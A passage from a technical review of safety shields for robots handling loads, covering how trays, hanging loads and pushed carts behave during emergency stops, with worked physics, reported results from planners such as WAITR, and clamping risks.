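| Lit candle | Laptop, books | 65% | 51% | 0% |
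| Knife | Balloons, paper towel | 49% | 31% | 0% |

A filter against collisions was enough for the sponge but did little for the cup of water. The full filter did not slow people down in a separate task of moving bottles, where they completed 132 transfers an hour with it and 120 without it.

The zeros in the last column show that the arm obeyed the constraints it was given, but not that these were the right ones. The team checked this by comparing the language model's answers with a list of more than 50 correct constraints. When asked one question at a time, the model found 99% of them, but only 60% of the constraints it produced were correct. When it had to answer everything at once, it found 78%, and only 29% of the constraints it produced were correct. Finding nearly all the correct constraints matters more for safety than avoiding unnecessary ones, because an unnecessary constraint makes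 the arm take a detour, while a missing one may lead to a damaged laptop. But the team had adjusted the questions until the answers on this list were good enough, so the model may do worse with other objects.

The filter also ignores the held object's size in its rule about the laptop, which constrains only the position of the end-effector. If the robot holds a 40 cm wide tray at its center and keeps its hand 15 cm to the side of the laptop, the rule is met even though 5 cm of the tray, perhaps with a cup on it, hangs over the keyboard. The extra link would close this gap if the same constraint applied to every capsule of the held object.

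Labels of this kind could also help a robot choose contact limits. If it recognises a knife, it can use the limits for an edge, and if it recognises a sponge, it can use the limits for a blunt object and move much faster. A robot that is unsure should treat the object as sharp, because mistaking a sponge for a knife only wastes time, while mistaking a knife for a sponge raises the limit for a clamped hand from 0.02 J to 0.49 J.

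## What if the load can slip, tip or swing?

Modelling an object as an extra link works only while the object moves rigidly with the gripper. Only friction keeps a cup moving with its tray, and a crate on a cable lags behind the crane. The fail-safe trajectory can itself cause an accident, because a hard stop may slide the cup off the tray or swing the crate into someone.

### How quickly a loaded tray can stop

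Suppose a cup stands on a level tray and the friction coefficient between them is $\mu = 0.3$. Friction can push the cup with at most 0.3 times its weight, so it can slow the cup by at most

$$\mu g = 0.3 \times 9.81 = 2.9\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

The tray therefore needs at least $v/\mu g = 0.34$ s and $v^2/2\mu g = 0.17$ m to stop from 1 m/s without the cup slipping.

Braking the arm in 0.1 s doesn't stop the cup any sooner. The tray stops after 5 cm, but the cup travels about 17 cm if friction is as strong while it slides as before it slips. The cup therefore slides about 12 cm along the tray and falls off if the edge is closer than that.

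Tall objects may tip before they slip. If the centre of mass is at height $h_c$ above the middle of a round base of radius $r$, the object tips once the deceleration exceeds $gr/h_c$. A cup with a 3 cm radius and its centre of mass 5 cm up would tip at 5.9 m/s², so it slips first. A bottle with the same base and its centre of mass 15 cm up tips at 2.0 m/s², so the tray needs 0.25 m to stop.

A robot that brakes gently needs more clear space around it. SARA shield assumes that a hand moves at up to 1.6 m/s, so the hand covers 0.54 m during the gentle 0.34 s stop and 0.16 m during the harder 0.1 s stop. Once the tray's path is added, the robot has to start braking when the hand is 0.71 m away for the gentle stop and 0.21 m away for the harder one. If a hand appears at 0.4 m, the robot cannot stop in a way that both avoids the hand and keeps the cup on the tray. The designer can decide beforehand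 which harm is worse, and the answer may differ for a cup of pens and a cup of boiling water. Alternatively, the robot can drive more slowly near people, since at 0.5 m/s the gentle stop needs a gap of only 0.31 m.

Tilting the tray also helps. With its front edge raised by 15°, the tray can slow the cup at up to

$$g\tan(15^\circ + \arctan 0.3) = 6.1\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

about twice the limit for a level tray. The arm needs time to tilt the tray, though, and an emergency leaves little.

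Liquids can also spill while the cup stays in place. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) describes a test with a Franka robot arm carrying water. A stop planned without considering the liquid took 0.73 s, and the water tilted by 22.3° and spilled. A stop planned with the liquid in mind took 0.87 s and reduced the tilt to 5.3°. The difference was only 0.14 s in this one trajectory, but the robot has to start braking that much earlier.

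### WAITR: a planner for objects on a tray

*Serving Time* (Brei, Michaux and colleagues, 2023) presents WAITR, a planner that keeps an unsecured object in place throughout a motion, including the final stop. The name stands for Wrench Analysis for Inertial Transport using Reachability, where a wrench is a force together with a turning moment. WAITR adds conditions on the contact between object and tray to ARMOUR, the planner for arms with uncertain loads.

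WAITR treats the tray as part of the arm's last link, and the cup as one more link, attached to the tray by an imaginary fixed joint directly below the cup's centre of mass. A standard algorithm then works outwards from the robot's base to find how each link moves, and back inwards to find the force and moment that each joint must transmit. The force and moment at the imaginary joint are those the tray must exert on the cup to carry it along.

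A real joint could supply any force, but a tray can only push upwards and resist sliding through friction. Let $f = (f_x, f_y, f_z)$ be the required force, with $z$ perpendicular to the tray, $n$ the required moment and $\hat{n}$ the unit vector along $z$. The cup stays in place if

$$\begin{aligned}
-f_z &\le 0 && \text{(no separation)},\\
f_x^2 + f_y^2 - \mu^2 f_z^2 &\le 0 && \text{(no slipping)},\\
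\lVert \hat{n} \times n\rVert^2 - r^2 f_z^2 &\le 0 && \text{(no tipping)}.
\end{aligned}$$

If $f_z$ is negative, the tray would have to pull the cup down to keep it in contact, which it can't do, so the cup lifts off. The slip condition compares the sideways force with the maximum friction force. In the tipping condition, dividing the moment by $f_z$ gives the distance from the imaginary joint to the point where the tray's upward push effectively acts. This point must lie within the circle of contact, because the tray can push only where it touches the cup. On a level tray, the slip and tipping conditions reduce to the limits $\mu g$ and $gr/h_c$ used above.

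The conditions omit torque about the vertical axis. This hardly matters for a small round cup, but a long box on a turning tray needs friction to resist twisting as well as sliding. *Dual-Arm Box Manipulation via Online Inertial Estimation and Convex Wrench Optimization* (2026) uses a combined limit for a box squeezed between two arms, so the more twisting the contact resists, the less sideways force it can withstand.

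### Checking every possible load at every moment

The cup's mass and inertia are uncertain, and the arm doesn't follow its plan perfectly. WAITR therefore calculates sets that contain every contact force and moment that could occur. It stores them as polynomial zonotopes, which are sets described by polynomials whose variables each range from −1 to 1.

For example, suppose an object weighs between 0.95 and 1.05 kg and accelerates at 1.9 to 2.1 m/s². With one variable for the mass and one for the acceleration, the force in newtons is

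$$(1 + 0.05x)(2 + 0.1y) = 2 + 0.1x + 0.1y + 0.005xy.$$

Setting every term to its largest value gives an upper bound of 2.205 N. An ordinary zonotope has no $xy$ term, so its description would be looser.

Polynomials also keep track of quantities that vary together. A heavier cup needs more force to brake, but it also presses harder on the tray, so friction increases in proportion. The calculation retains this link because the same $x$ appears in both forces. A program that stored the forces as two separate ranges would have to allow for a cup that is heavy when it brakes and light when it presses on the tray.

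Time gets a variable of its own. WAITR cuts each plan into short intervals and bounds the forces over each whole interval, so the cup cannot slip unnoticed between two sampled moments. The choice of trajectory is also a variable, with one number $k_j$ between −1 and 1 for each joint. WAITR calculates the sets for all trajectories at once and then inserts particular values of $k$ to test a candidate. The optimisation is

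$$\min_k\ \text{cost}(k) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sup h_{\text{sep}},\ \sup h_{\text{slip}},\ \sup h_{\text{tip}} \le 0 \ \text{ in every interval},$$

where $h_{\text{sep}}$, $h_{\text{slip}}$ and $h_{\text{tip}}$ are the left-hand sides of the three conditions and $\sup$ is an upper bound. The cost is the distance to the next waypoint, and ARMOUR's limits on obstacles, joints and motors apply too. Any $k$ that meets the constraints is safe under the model's assumptions, even if it isn't the best one.

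Like ARMOUR, WAITR ends every plan with a stop in case the search for the next plan fails. It checks the three conditions throughout each two-second plan, so the cup should stay on the tray during the stop too.

### How WAITR performed

Brei and colleagues simulated 100 trials with a seven-joint Kinova arm, each with ten small boxes as obstacles. They tried two sources of waypoints. One drew a straight line to the goal without checking for obstacles, and the other searched a graph of collision-free positions in which the tray was level.

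| Method | Goals reached | Safe stops | Contact conditions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAITR, straight-line waypoints | 44 | 56 | 0 |
| WAITR, graph waypoints | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| ARMOUR, graph waypoints | 64 | 30 | 6 |

Poor waypoints made WAITR stop more often but never made it lose the object. ARMOUR broke the contact conditions in six trials even though its waypoints kept the tray level, because nothing constrained the tray between waypoints. It also reached 27 fewer goals than WAITR with the same waypoints, which is surprising for a planner with fewer constraints. Broken contact conditions account for only six of those trials.

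On the real arm, Brei and colleagues covered the tray with duct tape, which gave a friction coefficient of 0.36, and added random noise to the waypoints so that the tray was no longer level. Both planners avoided two obstacles, but the object stayed on the tray only under WAITR and slipped off under ARMOUR. In a second experiment, WAITR carried a plastic cup of metal nuts, with a friction coefficient of 0.60, in three consecutive runs. Before the last run, the team removed 28 g of nuts without updating the model. This was 4.73% of the object's mass, within the 5% that WAITR allowed for, and the cup stayed in place.

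These tests examine tilting more than hard braking. In the simulations, each joint could turn by at most 2.5° during a two-second plan. Turning that far from rest accelerates a tray 1 m from the joint at about 0.06 m/s², roughly a fiftieth of the limit for the cup in the earlier example. At such speeds, an object slips mainly because the tray tilts too far. With a friction coefficient of 0.36, that happens at about 20°. The proof also covers faster motion, but the experiments barely test it.

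The proof assumes that the gripper never loses its hold on the tray, that the contact area is a circle and that the friction coefficient is known. The last assumption is the easiest to deal with, because a lower coefficient only makes the slip condition stricter. A designer can therefore enter the lowest plausible value and accept slower motion, although a wet tray may have even less friction than that.

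The grip is harder to guarantee, and Brei and colleagues leave it to future work. *Safe and Steerable Geometric Motion Policies for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) mentions a partial solution, a barrier-function filter that prevents slipping while the fingers adjust an existing grasp. The dual-arm method for boxes keeps a safety margin within its friction limit, but the margin covers errors in the sideways and twisting loads, not a loss of squeezing force.

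WAITR's guarantee also covers only the stopping manoeuvre it has checked. If someone presses the emergency button and the motors brake as hard as they can, the robot no longer follows that manoeuvre. Like ARMOUR, WAITR requires obstacles to stand still, so it doesn't cover a moving person, the obstacle most likely to force a sudden stop when a robot serves people.

### Taller loads and walking robots

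A sealed cardboard box could have its centre of mass almost anywhere, so a 5% margin is of little use. *Robust Nonprehensile Object Transportation with Uncertain Inertial Parameters* (Heins and Schoellig, 2024) describes WAITR's motions as quite slow and aims to have a robot carry tall boxes quickly without knowing how they were packed.

Their planner assumes that the centre of mass lies somewhere within a smaller box inside the real one. It plans for eight imaginary objects at once, each with its centre of mass at a different corner of the smaller box. A motion that keeps all eight in place also works for an object with its centre of mass anywhere in the smaller box, because the wrench that object requires is a weighted average of the eight objects' wrenches, and the tray can supply any such average. For a single object, the mass cancels out for the same reason as in the cup example.

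In simulation, the robust planner delivered the box in every run, across 135 combinations of goal, centre of mass and inertia at each of several box heights. Planners that assumed a single position for the centre of mass failed more often as the box grew taller. In the real-robot test, the box was 56 cm tall with a 15 cm square base and had a bottle of sugar in one corner. The robust planner completed all its runs, but both simpler planners dropped the box.

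With the tall box, the robust planner limited the arm to 0.87 m/s² and 1.08 m/s, compared with more than 4 m/s² and 2 m/s for the simpler planners. Stopping from 1.08 m/s at 0.87 m/s² takes about 1.2 s and 0.67 m. If the box's centre of mass is at the top and 1.5 cm from the edge of the base, the box tips at 0.26 m/s² on a level tray, so the arm has to tilt the tray to reach 0.87 m/s².

The guarantee is weaker than WAITR's in one respect, because the planner penalizes small violations of its contact conditions rather than forbidding them. Heins and Schoellig therefore check each finished trajectory separately against every physically possible distribution of mass. This takes about 2.2 s for each point in time they check, which is fine for a route planned in advance but far too slow for a shield. *Keep it Upright* (2023), an earlier system from the same line of work, replanned fast enough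 to dodge a thrown volleyball while balancing a bottle, but it relied on known object properties.

A walking robot shakes its load with every step. In *Robust Nonprehensile Object Transport with Quadruped Robots*, Teimoorzadeh, Pretto and colleagues (2026) plan the motion of a cylinder that stands loose on a four-legged robot's back. They choose trajectories whose outcome changes least when the load's mass, inertia or friction differs from the estimate. The cylinder slid about 50% less than with a fixed orientation and 30% less than on a straight-line path. In 180 trials on the real robot with its standard controller, the load slid more around the middle of the motion and then slid partway back, ending nearer its starting place than on a straight path. A collision rule that models the load as fixed to the robot still needs a bound on how far the load can slide.

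*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a humanoid would fall if an emergency stop simply cut its power, so it must run a controller that keeps it balanced. The paper trains a neural network to predict, from the robot's state at that moment, whether this controller can succeed. The same method could suit a loose load, such as a cup on a tray, if the state included the cup's position and the tray's tilt, although a learned prediction is weaker than a proof.

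### A tray on ropes

Hanging the tray from ropes protects the cup but makes stopping the robot less useful. In *Robotic Nonprehensile Object Transportation with a Hanging Tray*, Heins and Schoellig (2026) let a tray swing freely below a stationary arm on a moving base. When the base accelerates, the tray swings until the force on the object points mostly into the tray. In simulation with a friction coefficient of 0.1, an object slipped on a rigid tray above 0.98 m/s² but stayed in place on the hanging tray up to about 3 m/s².

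On the real robot, a cup and a bottle moved by at most 3 mm on the hanging tray and by more than 20 mm on the rigid one. They slid on the rigid tray even though the robot accelerated at no more than 1 m/s² and the measured friction should have held both objects up to at least 2.2 m/s². Heins and Schoellig attribute the sliding to vibration and other effects outside the model. A shield that calculates its acceleration limit from $\mu g$ therefore needs a generous margin below that limit.

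A hanging tray also stores energy. In one simulation, the base accelerated steadily at 0.5 m/s² for 2 s and then kept pushing against the tray's swing relative to the base. The object began to slip 4.7 s in. The same acceleration would never have made it slip on a rigid tray. So limiting acceleration is not enough for a hanging tray, and the shield has to include the swing in the state.

When the robot arrives, its base makes short movements that damp the swing within a few seconds. A safety stop that freezes the base would prevent these movements, and the tray would keep swinging beside the person the stop was meant to protect.

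### Where a hanging load can go after the stop

A crane shows the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose a load hangs straight down on a cable of length $L = 2$ m and moves at $v = 1$ m/s with the trolley above it. If the trolley stops at once, the load swings forward until its kinetic energy has turned into height:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}v^2 = gL(1-\cos\theta), \qquad \theta = 13^\circ, \qquad L\sin\theta = 0.45\ \text{m}.$$

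The load swings 0.45 m past the stopping point, then almost as far to the other side, so a person behind the stopping point is also at risk. A full swing takes 2.8 s.

The trolley can avoid leftover swing by braking evenly over exactly one full swing. It then slows at 0.35 m/s² and travels 1.4 m, and the load never passes the trolley's final position. But the sudden stop is better for someone standing 1 m ahead, because the load reaches only 0.45 m. This differs from the cup on the tray, where braking harder did not shorten the load's path. *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (2026) cites several emergency-braking methods developed for overhead cranes.

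A shield can use the energy equation to find the load's occupancy after a stop. If the load is already at an angle $\theta_0$ and moving at speed $v$ when the trolley comes to rest, its largest possible angle satisfies

$$1-\cos\theta_{\max} = (1-\cos\theta_0) + \frac{v^2}{2gL}.$$

With $\theta_0 = 10^\circ$ and a speed of 1 m/s, the load can reach 0.56 m from the point below the trolley. It may swing in any direction, so the shield should keep a circle of this radius clear, enlarged by the size of the load.

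The test for "settled" also needs a longer time window. A swinging load stops for an instant at each end of its path and moves slowly just before and after, so it can appear settled during the half-second window that worked for a slipping tool. A window of half a full back-and-forth swing, here 1.4 s, always includes the moment when the load is fastest.

### Keeping the load clear while it moves

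Control barrier functions can cover a hanging load during flight, but the basic inequality is not enough. It limits how fast the distance to an obstacle may shrink at a given moment. A drone's command changes its acceleration, which affects its speed only a moment later, so the command doesn't appear in the inequality.

Rezaei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-NMPC*, solve this by going one derivative further. For a body $j$, either the drone or the load, they define

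$$h_j = \lVert p_j - p_o\rVert^2 - d_{\min,j}^2, \qquad \psi_j = \dot h_j + \kappa_1 h_j,$$

where $p_j$ and $p_o$ are the positions of the body and the obstacle, and $d_{\min,j}$ includes their sizes and a safety margin. The controller must then satisfy $\dot\psi_j + \kappa_2\psi_j \ge 0$, with positive constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$. This expression contains the acceleration, so the command can influence it while the obstacle is still some way off. A second constraint makes the controller remove energy from the system, including the energy of the swing.

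The team flew a 1.5 kg drone carrying a 0.2 kg load on a 0.5 m cable past an obstacle 20 times with each version of the controller.

| Controller | Entries into the forbidden zone | Solver failures | Overshoots of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance constraint | 16 | 19 | 0 |
| Plain constraint, with energy constraint | 14 | 17 | 0 |
| First-order barrier | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| First-order barrier, with energy constraint | 6 | 8 | 3 |
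| Second-order barrier | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Second-order barrier, with energy constraint | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The safety result comes from the second-order barrier, while the energy constraint stops the drone from overshooting its goal. With both, the median minimum clearance was 0.53 m, just above the required 0.5 m. The load swung by up to 55°, which put it 41 cm to the side of the drone. A filter that covered only the drone could therefore have missed a collision even with a generous margin.

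The moving obstacles in the simulations were other drones that followed the same avoidance rule. People don't reliably step aside like this. The controller also treats the load as a point with a safety radius, which suits a small parcel better than a ladder. It has no barrier for the cable.

Other methods cover more of the system. *Optimal Trajectory Planning for Cooperative Manipulation with Multiple Quadrotors* (2025) uses barrier functions to keep the load, the cables and several drones clear of obstacles. *Agile and Cooperative Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load* (2025) applies no-fly zones to both the drones and their shared load. In one test, the drones relied on momentum to pass through a gap in a configuration they could not have held while hovering. They could not have stopped halfway, so a shield would have had to check the whole passage before letting them start.

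*Optimization-free Smooth Control Barrier Function for Polygonal Collision Avoidance* (2025) represents objects by their outlines instead of as points, and demonstrates a filter that keeps a container crane clear of a moving obstacle.

Daş, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes*, deal with a crane whose base also moves. They put a small crane on a platform that imitated waves and had it lower a pipe 4 cm wide into a 5 cm opening. The safety function depends on the position of the pipe's lower end, and the controller also keeps that end inside a box of free space, which it updates from camera data. At each control step, the controller must satisfy

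$$h(\text{next state}) - h(\text{current state}) - \delta \ge -\alpha(h(\text{current state})),$$

where $\delta$ allows for errors in the model and for dips in $h$ between two steps. Without this allowance, the pipe violated the safety condition both in simulation and on the real crane. With it, the condition held in both.

The proof requires $\delta$ to cover the worst possible disturbance. Daş and colleagues estimate it during the run by testing a limited number of sampled states and assuming that the previous command still applies. This makes the crane less cautious in calm conditions, but if the samples miss the worst case, the proof no longer applies.

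## Where can a pushed cart or box go, and does stopping the robot make it safe?

When a braking robot's hands come off a cart, the cart keeps moving and only the floor slows it, whereas a crane's cable limits how far its load can swing. Whether a stopped robot is safe therefore depends on how far the object travels afterwards.

### How far an object coasts

Suppose an object of mass $m$ leaves the robot's hands at speed $v$. The floor resists its motion with a force $\mu m g$, where $\mu$ stands for friction under a sliding box or rolling resistance under a cart. The object stops once this force has used up its kinetic energy, which gives the coasting distance $d$:

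$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \mu m g\,d, \qquad d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}.$$

| Speed at release | Box, $\mu = 0.4$ | Cart, $\mu = 0.015$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.8 cm | 0.21 m |
| 0.6 m/s | 4.6 cm | 1.2 m |
| 1 m/s | 13 cm | 3.4 m |

Coasting distance doesn't depend on mass, so a 200 kg hospital bed coasts as far as the 60 kg cart from the same speed if both roll equally well. But at 1 m/s the bed has 100 J of kinetic energy and the cart has 30 J.

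If the robot brakes evenly from 1 m/s in 0.3 s, it travels 15 cm. The box would stop in 13 cm by itself, so it stays against the robot's hands and stops with them. The cart rolls away from the hands almost at once and stops more than 3 m ahead of the robot. After braking starts, an object therefore travels the robot's braking distance or its own coasting distance, whichever is longer. Treating a stopped robot as safe works for the box but not for the cart.

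Real floors can be worse than the table. If the floor falls by 1 cm per metre, gravity cancels two thirds of the cart's rolling resistance, and the cart travels 10 m. At 1.5 cm per metre it doesn't stop at all. A spinning object also slides farther, because friction has to use up the energy of the spin as well. For an object that turns at rate $\omega$ and has moment of inertia $mk^2$, a safe bound is

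$$d \le \frac{v^2 + k^2\omega^2}{2\mu g}.$$

A crate 60 cm square, released at 1 m/s while turning at 2 rad/s, could slide 16 cm instead of 13 cm. A shield should assume the lowest plausible resistance and the steepest plausible slope, because assuming an average floor can't guarantee safety.

### Four ways to make the stop safe

The shield's induction still works if every fail-safe trajectory ends with both the robot and the object at rest. But the shield then has to check the cart's occupancy for 6.8 s instead of 0.3 s, and someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost 11 m in 6.8 s. A shield that stopped the robot for anyone who might reach the rolling cart would rarely let it push a cart through a busy building.

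A 60 kg cart moving at 0.31 m/s transfers 1.6 J, the limit for the chest, to a standing person it hits. If the cart is released at 1 m/s, it rolls 3.4 m before stopping and slows to 0.31 m/s only after 3.1 m. Allowing contact below that speed therefore shortens the danger zone by only 0.3 m, so the designer has to change the fallback itself.

The simplest change is to push more slowly. The cart's coasting distance grows with the square of its speed, so a robot with a clear distance $D$ ahead of the cart can push at up to $\sqrt{2\mu g D}$, which is 0.54 m/s for 1 m and 0.38 m/s for 0.5 m. At 0.25 m/s, the cart coasts 21 cm and would transfer about 1 J to the leg of a standing person.

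A grip that can pull lets the robot brake the cart. Stopping the 60 kg cart from 1 m/s within half a metre takes 60 N. Rolling resistance supplies 9 N, and the robot must supply the other 51 N. For the same stop with the 200 kg bed, the robot would have to pull with about 170 N without its wheels or feet slipping. If the grip might fail, the shield must again assume that the load coasts the full distance. If the robot walks in front and pulls, a cart that keeps rolling after the robot stops will hit the robot rather than a person ahead.

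Brakes on the cart work even if the robot lets go, as long as springs apply them and the robot has to keep them released, as people do with many airport luggage trolleys. With locked wheels and a friction coefficient of 0.4, the cart stops in 13 cm, the same distance as the box. It decelerates at 3.9 m/s², which is enough to slide an unsecured cup off the cart or tip someone in a wheelchair forward.

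The last option is to keep the whole coasting distance clear. This is realistic in a warehouse aisle closed to people, but usually not in a hospital corridor with a door every few metres.

### Why slow pushing is still hard to predict

Most research on pushing ignores coasting by assuming *quasi-static* motion, in which the object moves only while the robot pushes it. *The Motion of a Pushed, Sliding Workpiece* (Peshkin and Sanderson, 1988) states the condition as $v^2 \ll X g \mu$, where $X$ is the precision one needs, so the coasting distance must be tiny compared with $X$. At 0.1 m/s the box coasts 1.3 mm, so the assumption is good to about a centimetre. The cart coasts 3.4 cm at the same speed, which is too far for the assumption to hold at that precision.

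Even a slowly moving object may turn as it moves, and how fast it turns depends on how its weight is spread over the floor. *Let's Push Things Forward* (2019), a survey of robot pushing, names this unknown pressure distribution as a key difficulty. A rigid crate on a rigid floor may touch it at only three points, and a grain of grit can move those points. The crate turns faster when its weight rests mostly near the middle than when it rests near the edges.

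In 1986 Matthew Mason showed that whether the object turns clockwise or anticlockwise doesn't depend on the pressure. *A Quasi-static Model and Simulation Approach for Pushing, Grasping, and Jamming* (2019) calls this result the voting theorem. The theorem uses three lines drawn forward from the contact point. One follows the pusher's motion, and the other two mark the *friction cone*, the range of directions in which the pusher can apply force without slipping. The object turns clockwise if at least two of the lines pass to the left of the centre of pressure, and anticlockwise if at least two pass to the right.

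A shield also has to account for how fast the object turns. Peshkin and Sanderson describe each possible motion as a rotation about some point on the floor and look for all the points that any pattern of pressure under the object could produce. They replace the object with the smallest disc centred on its centre of mass that contains it, because any pressure that could occur under the object could also occur under the disc. The farthest rotation centre gives the slowest turn.

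Let $c$ be the distance from the contact point to the centre of mass, $a$ the radius of the disc, and $\beta$ the angle between the direction of pushing and the line from the contact to the centre of mass. If the contact doesn't slip, the angle grows with the distance pushed, $x$, at a rate between

$$\frac{c\,\sin\beta}{a^2+c^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2\sin\beta}{c}.$$

The lower rate comes from Peshkin and Sanderson, apart from a correction they consider negligible. The upper rate follows from another of Mason's results, the bisector bound, by which the rotation centre cannot be closer to the contact than to the centre of pressure.

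### From a rate of turning to a reachable set

Adding up these rates over a whole push gives

$$\tan\frac{\beta}{2} = e^{\kappa x}\,\tan\frac{\beta_0}{2}, \qquad \frac{c}{a^2+c^2} \le \kappa \le \frac{2}{c},$$

where $\beta_0$ is the angle at the start. Suppose a robot pushes the 60 cm crate with one fingertip, 2.6 cm off centre, so that $\beta_0 = 5^\circ$. After 30 cm, $\beta$ lies between 7° and 36°, which means that the crate has turned by somewhere between 2° and 31°. After 50 cm the range is 4° to 96°.

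A program computes the occupancy by placing the crate's outline at every angle in the range, for every fingertip position, and taking the whole area covered. In this example, the side of the crate may have moved outwards by 2 cm or by 26 cm after the first 30 cm of pushing. If the robot then brakes, the program also has to add the coasting distance in every direction the crate might be moving.

Such a wide range would often stop a robot. *A Fast Stochastic Contact Model for Planar Pushing and Grasping* (2017) criticizes the classical results as worst-case guarantees that tend to be overly conservative. The proof of these results also has a gap, because Peshkin and Sanderson tested hundreds of thousands of random three-point supports to find the boundary of their set but could not prove that no other pressure falls outside it.

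Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2017), in *Exact Bounds on the Contact Driven Motion of a Sliding Object*, replace both estimates with an exact calculation for an object whose centre of pressure is known. They pick a rate of turning and calculate, for each point of the object's base, the friction torque about the contact if all the weight rested there. Each point has three coordinates, two for its position on the base and one for its torque. Any real pressure distribution gives a weighted average of these points, so their *convex hull*, the smallest convex shape around them, contains every possible combination of centre of pressure and torque. A fingertip that touches at one point can't apply a torque about that point, so the friction torque must be zero. The rate is possible exactly if the hull contains the known centre of pressure with zero torque. The possible rates form one unbroken interval,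 so they can find its two ends by repeatedly halving the search range.

Huang and colleagues simulated pulling objects about 16 cm across, starting 90° from their stable direction, and measured the worst-case distance the robot had to pull to bring them within 1° of it. For objects from a standard pushing dataset, this distance averaged 1.35 m with the disc bound and 0.67 m with the exact bound. If at least half of the base was sure to touch the table, 0.36 m was enough.

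Huang and colleagues used pulling because it reduces uncertainty. A pulled object swings round until its centre of pressure trails directly behind the contact, while a pushed object tends to turn away from the line of the push. In 76 trials with a small acrylic plate, the robot finished on average 4 mm and 4.4° from the target, and up to 3 mm of that came from play between the finger and the hole it pulled on. They also drew the area that the plate could sweep, which a shield needs. The calculation is too slow to repeat during a run, so their planner uses smooth curves fitted to bounds computed beforehand. A shield using these curves would have to add a margin for the fitting error.

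A robot can avoid most of this uncertainty by pushing with two hands or a flat bar. *Stable Pushing* (Lynch and Mason, 1996) shows that, with several contact points, some pushing directions keep the object fixed to the pusher, and it uses these pushes to plan paths among obstacles. *Locally controllable polygons by stable pushing* (Lynch, 1997) adds that a robot can carry out these plans without feedback. During a stable push, the crate counts as an extra link of the robot, like a box in the gripper. The crate stays fixed only while the robot pushes, so the fail-safe trajectory still has to allow for the coasting distance.

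None of these bounds transfers directly to a cart, because they assume equal friction in every direction, whereas a fixed wheel rolls easily forwards and resists sideways motion. Swivel castors left pointing sideways can also steer the cart off course for the first few centimetres. A shield for a cart therefore needs bounds on the castor angles as well as the load.

### When the contact slides or breaks

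The rates above assume that the contact sticks. It sticks as long as the sideways force stays within the friction cone:

$$|f_t| \le \mu_c f_n,$$

where $f_n$ is the force pressing into the object, $f_t$ the force along its surface and $\mu_c$ the friction coefficient at the contact. At the edge of the cone the pusher slides along the object, to one side or the other. If $f_n$ drops to zero, the two separate. Each of these four contact modes has its own equations of motion.

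The mode often cannot be predicted. Peshkin and Sanderson found pushes in which the contact may stick or slide, depending on the unknown pressure. The reachable set then branches, and the program has to follow each mode separately. Two hands with four modes each give 16 combinations, so ten steps of branching give over a trillion sequences. A practical program would merge branches that lie close together and accept a somewhat larger set.

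If the robot's fingertip runs into a round bin 40 cm across, slightly off centre, the bin slides along for a while and then slips off to one side. Peshkin and Sanderson's formula shows that a fingertip 5 cm off centre can push the bin for up to about 0.8 m before it slips off, and one 1 cm off centre for up to about 1.5 m. If the robot aims at the middle and its camera is accurate to 1 cm, the bin may end up on either side of the robot's path, so the shield has to keep both sides clear.

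Impacts also cause branching. Suppose the front of the 60 kg cart, 60 cm wide and rolling at 1 m/s, hits two door posts at the same moment, and assume that nothing bounces. If the impact with the left post acts an instant earlier, the cart ends up turning one way at about 0.17 rad/s, and if the right one acts first, it turns the other way at the same rate. If the two forces build up together, the cart stops. The shield could not use any sensor to predict which of these will happen.

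Halm and Posa (2019), in *Modeling and Analysis of Non-unique Behaviors in Multiple Frictional Impacts*, note that such simultaneous impacts are common in robotics. Their model allows the impact forces to act in every order and every mixture, and returns the set of velocities the object could have afterwards. In the door example, that set contains every rate of turning between the two extremes. They also prove that every solution of the model comes to an end, which matters because a shield can't use a calculation that might run forever. *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous, Inelastic, Frictional Impacts* (2021) develops the set-valued approach further.

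At impact, a shield can replace the velocities in the cart's reachable set with all the velocities the model allows, then compute where the cart could coast. Most simulators choose a single outcome for each impact, so a shield that relied on one simulated run could verify safety for a left turn without checking whether a right turn is also safe.

### A person between the cart and the wall

The SARA shield checks for clamping only between robot links and fixed surroundings, so it does not detect when the cart presses a person against a wall. Running the same test on every tracked object would fix this. Clamping is possible if, at any time before the cart comes to rest, the gap between the cart's occupancy and the wall could become narrower than a body part that might be in it.

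This test must account for uncertainty in the crate's path as well as how far it coasts. For example, the 60 cm crate might move parallel to a wall with a 30 cm gap between them, which is wide enough for a person's leg. If the robot pushes with one fingertip, the crate's side may swing out by 26 cm, leaving 4 cm, which is too narrow for the leg. A check that assumed a straight path would miss this danger.

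A cart can also clamp someone against another object that is free to move. If a person stands between the rolling 60 kg cart and a second, identical cart with its brakes off, and the first cart arrives at 1 m/s, up to 15 J goes into squeezing the body, modelled as a spring between two masses. That is half as much as with a wall behind the person, but still more than nine times the chest limit. A shield that counts only fixed surroundings would class the contact with the first cart as free. The shield should therefore count furniture on wheels as a possible clamping surface, using its mass if that is known and treating it as a wall if not.

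After an impact, a person can push a free-rolling cart away with about 9 N, but pushing back a cart with locked brakes takes about 235 N, which someone pinned by the chest may not manage. A robot standing still directly behind the cart also blocks it. Measures that shorten the cart's coast can therefore keep a person clamped for longer. On a level floor, a better fallback would be to brake the cart to a stop, then release the brakes and back the robot away, but on a slope the brakes have to stay on.

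### Limiting the force when someone blocks the object

Ordinary pushing controllers make clamping worse. If a person blocks the object, it falls behind its planned path, and the controller pushes harder to catch up. *Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation* (Cufino, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for a robot that pushes a rack of test tubes across a hospital table.

The robot arm behaves like a spring. The controller places an imaginary target point slightly inside the rack, and the arm pushes with a force proportional to the distance between that point and the contact. Many times a second, the controller predicts how the rack will move, allowing for the contact to stick or slide in either direction, and chooses how to change the force and where along the edge to push. The prediction uses a simplified *limit surface*, which describes all combinations of force and torque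 that friction under the rack can exert. It gives one likely motion, not a bound on every possible motion, so it can't replace the reachable set.

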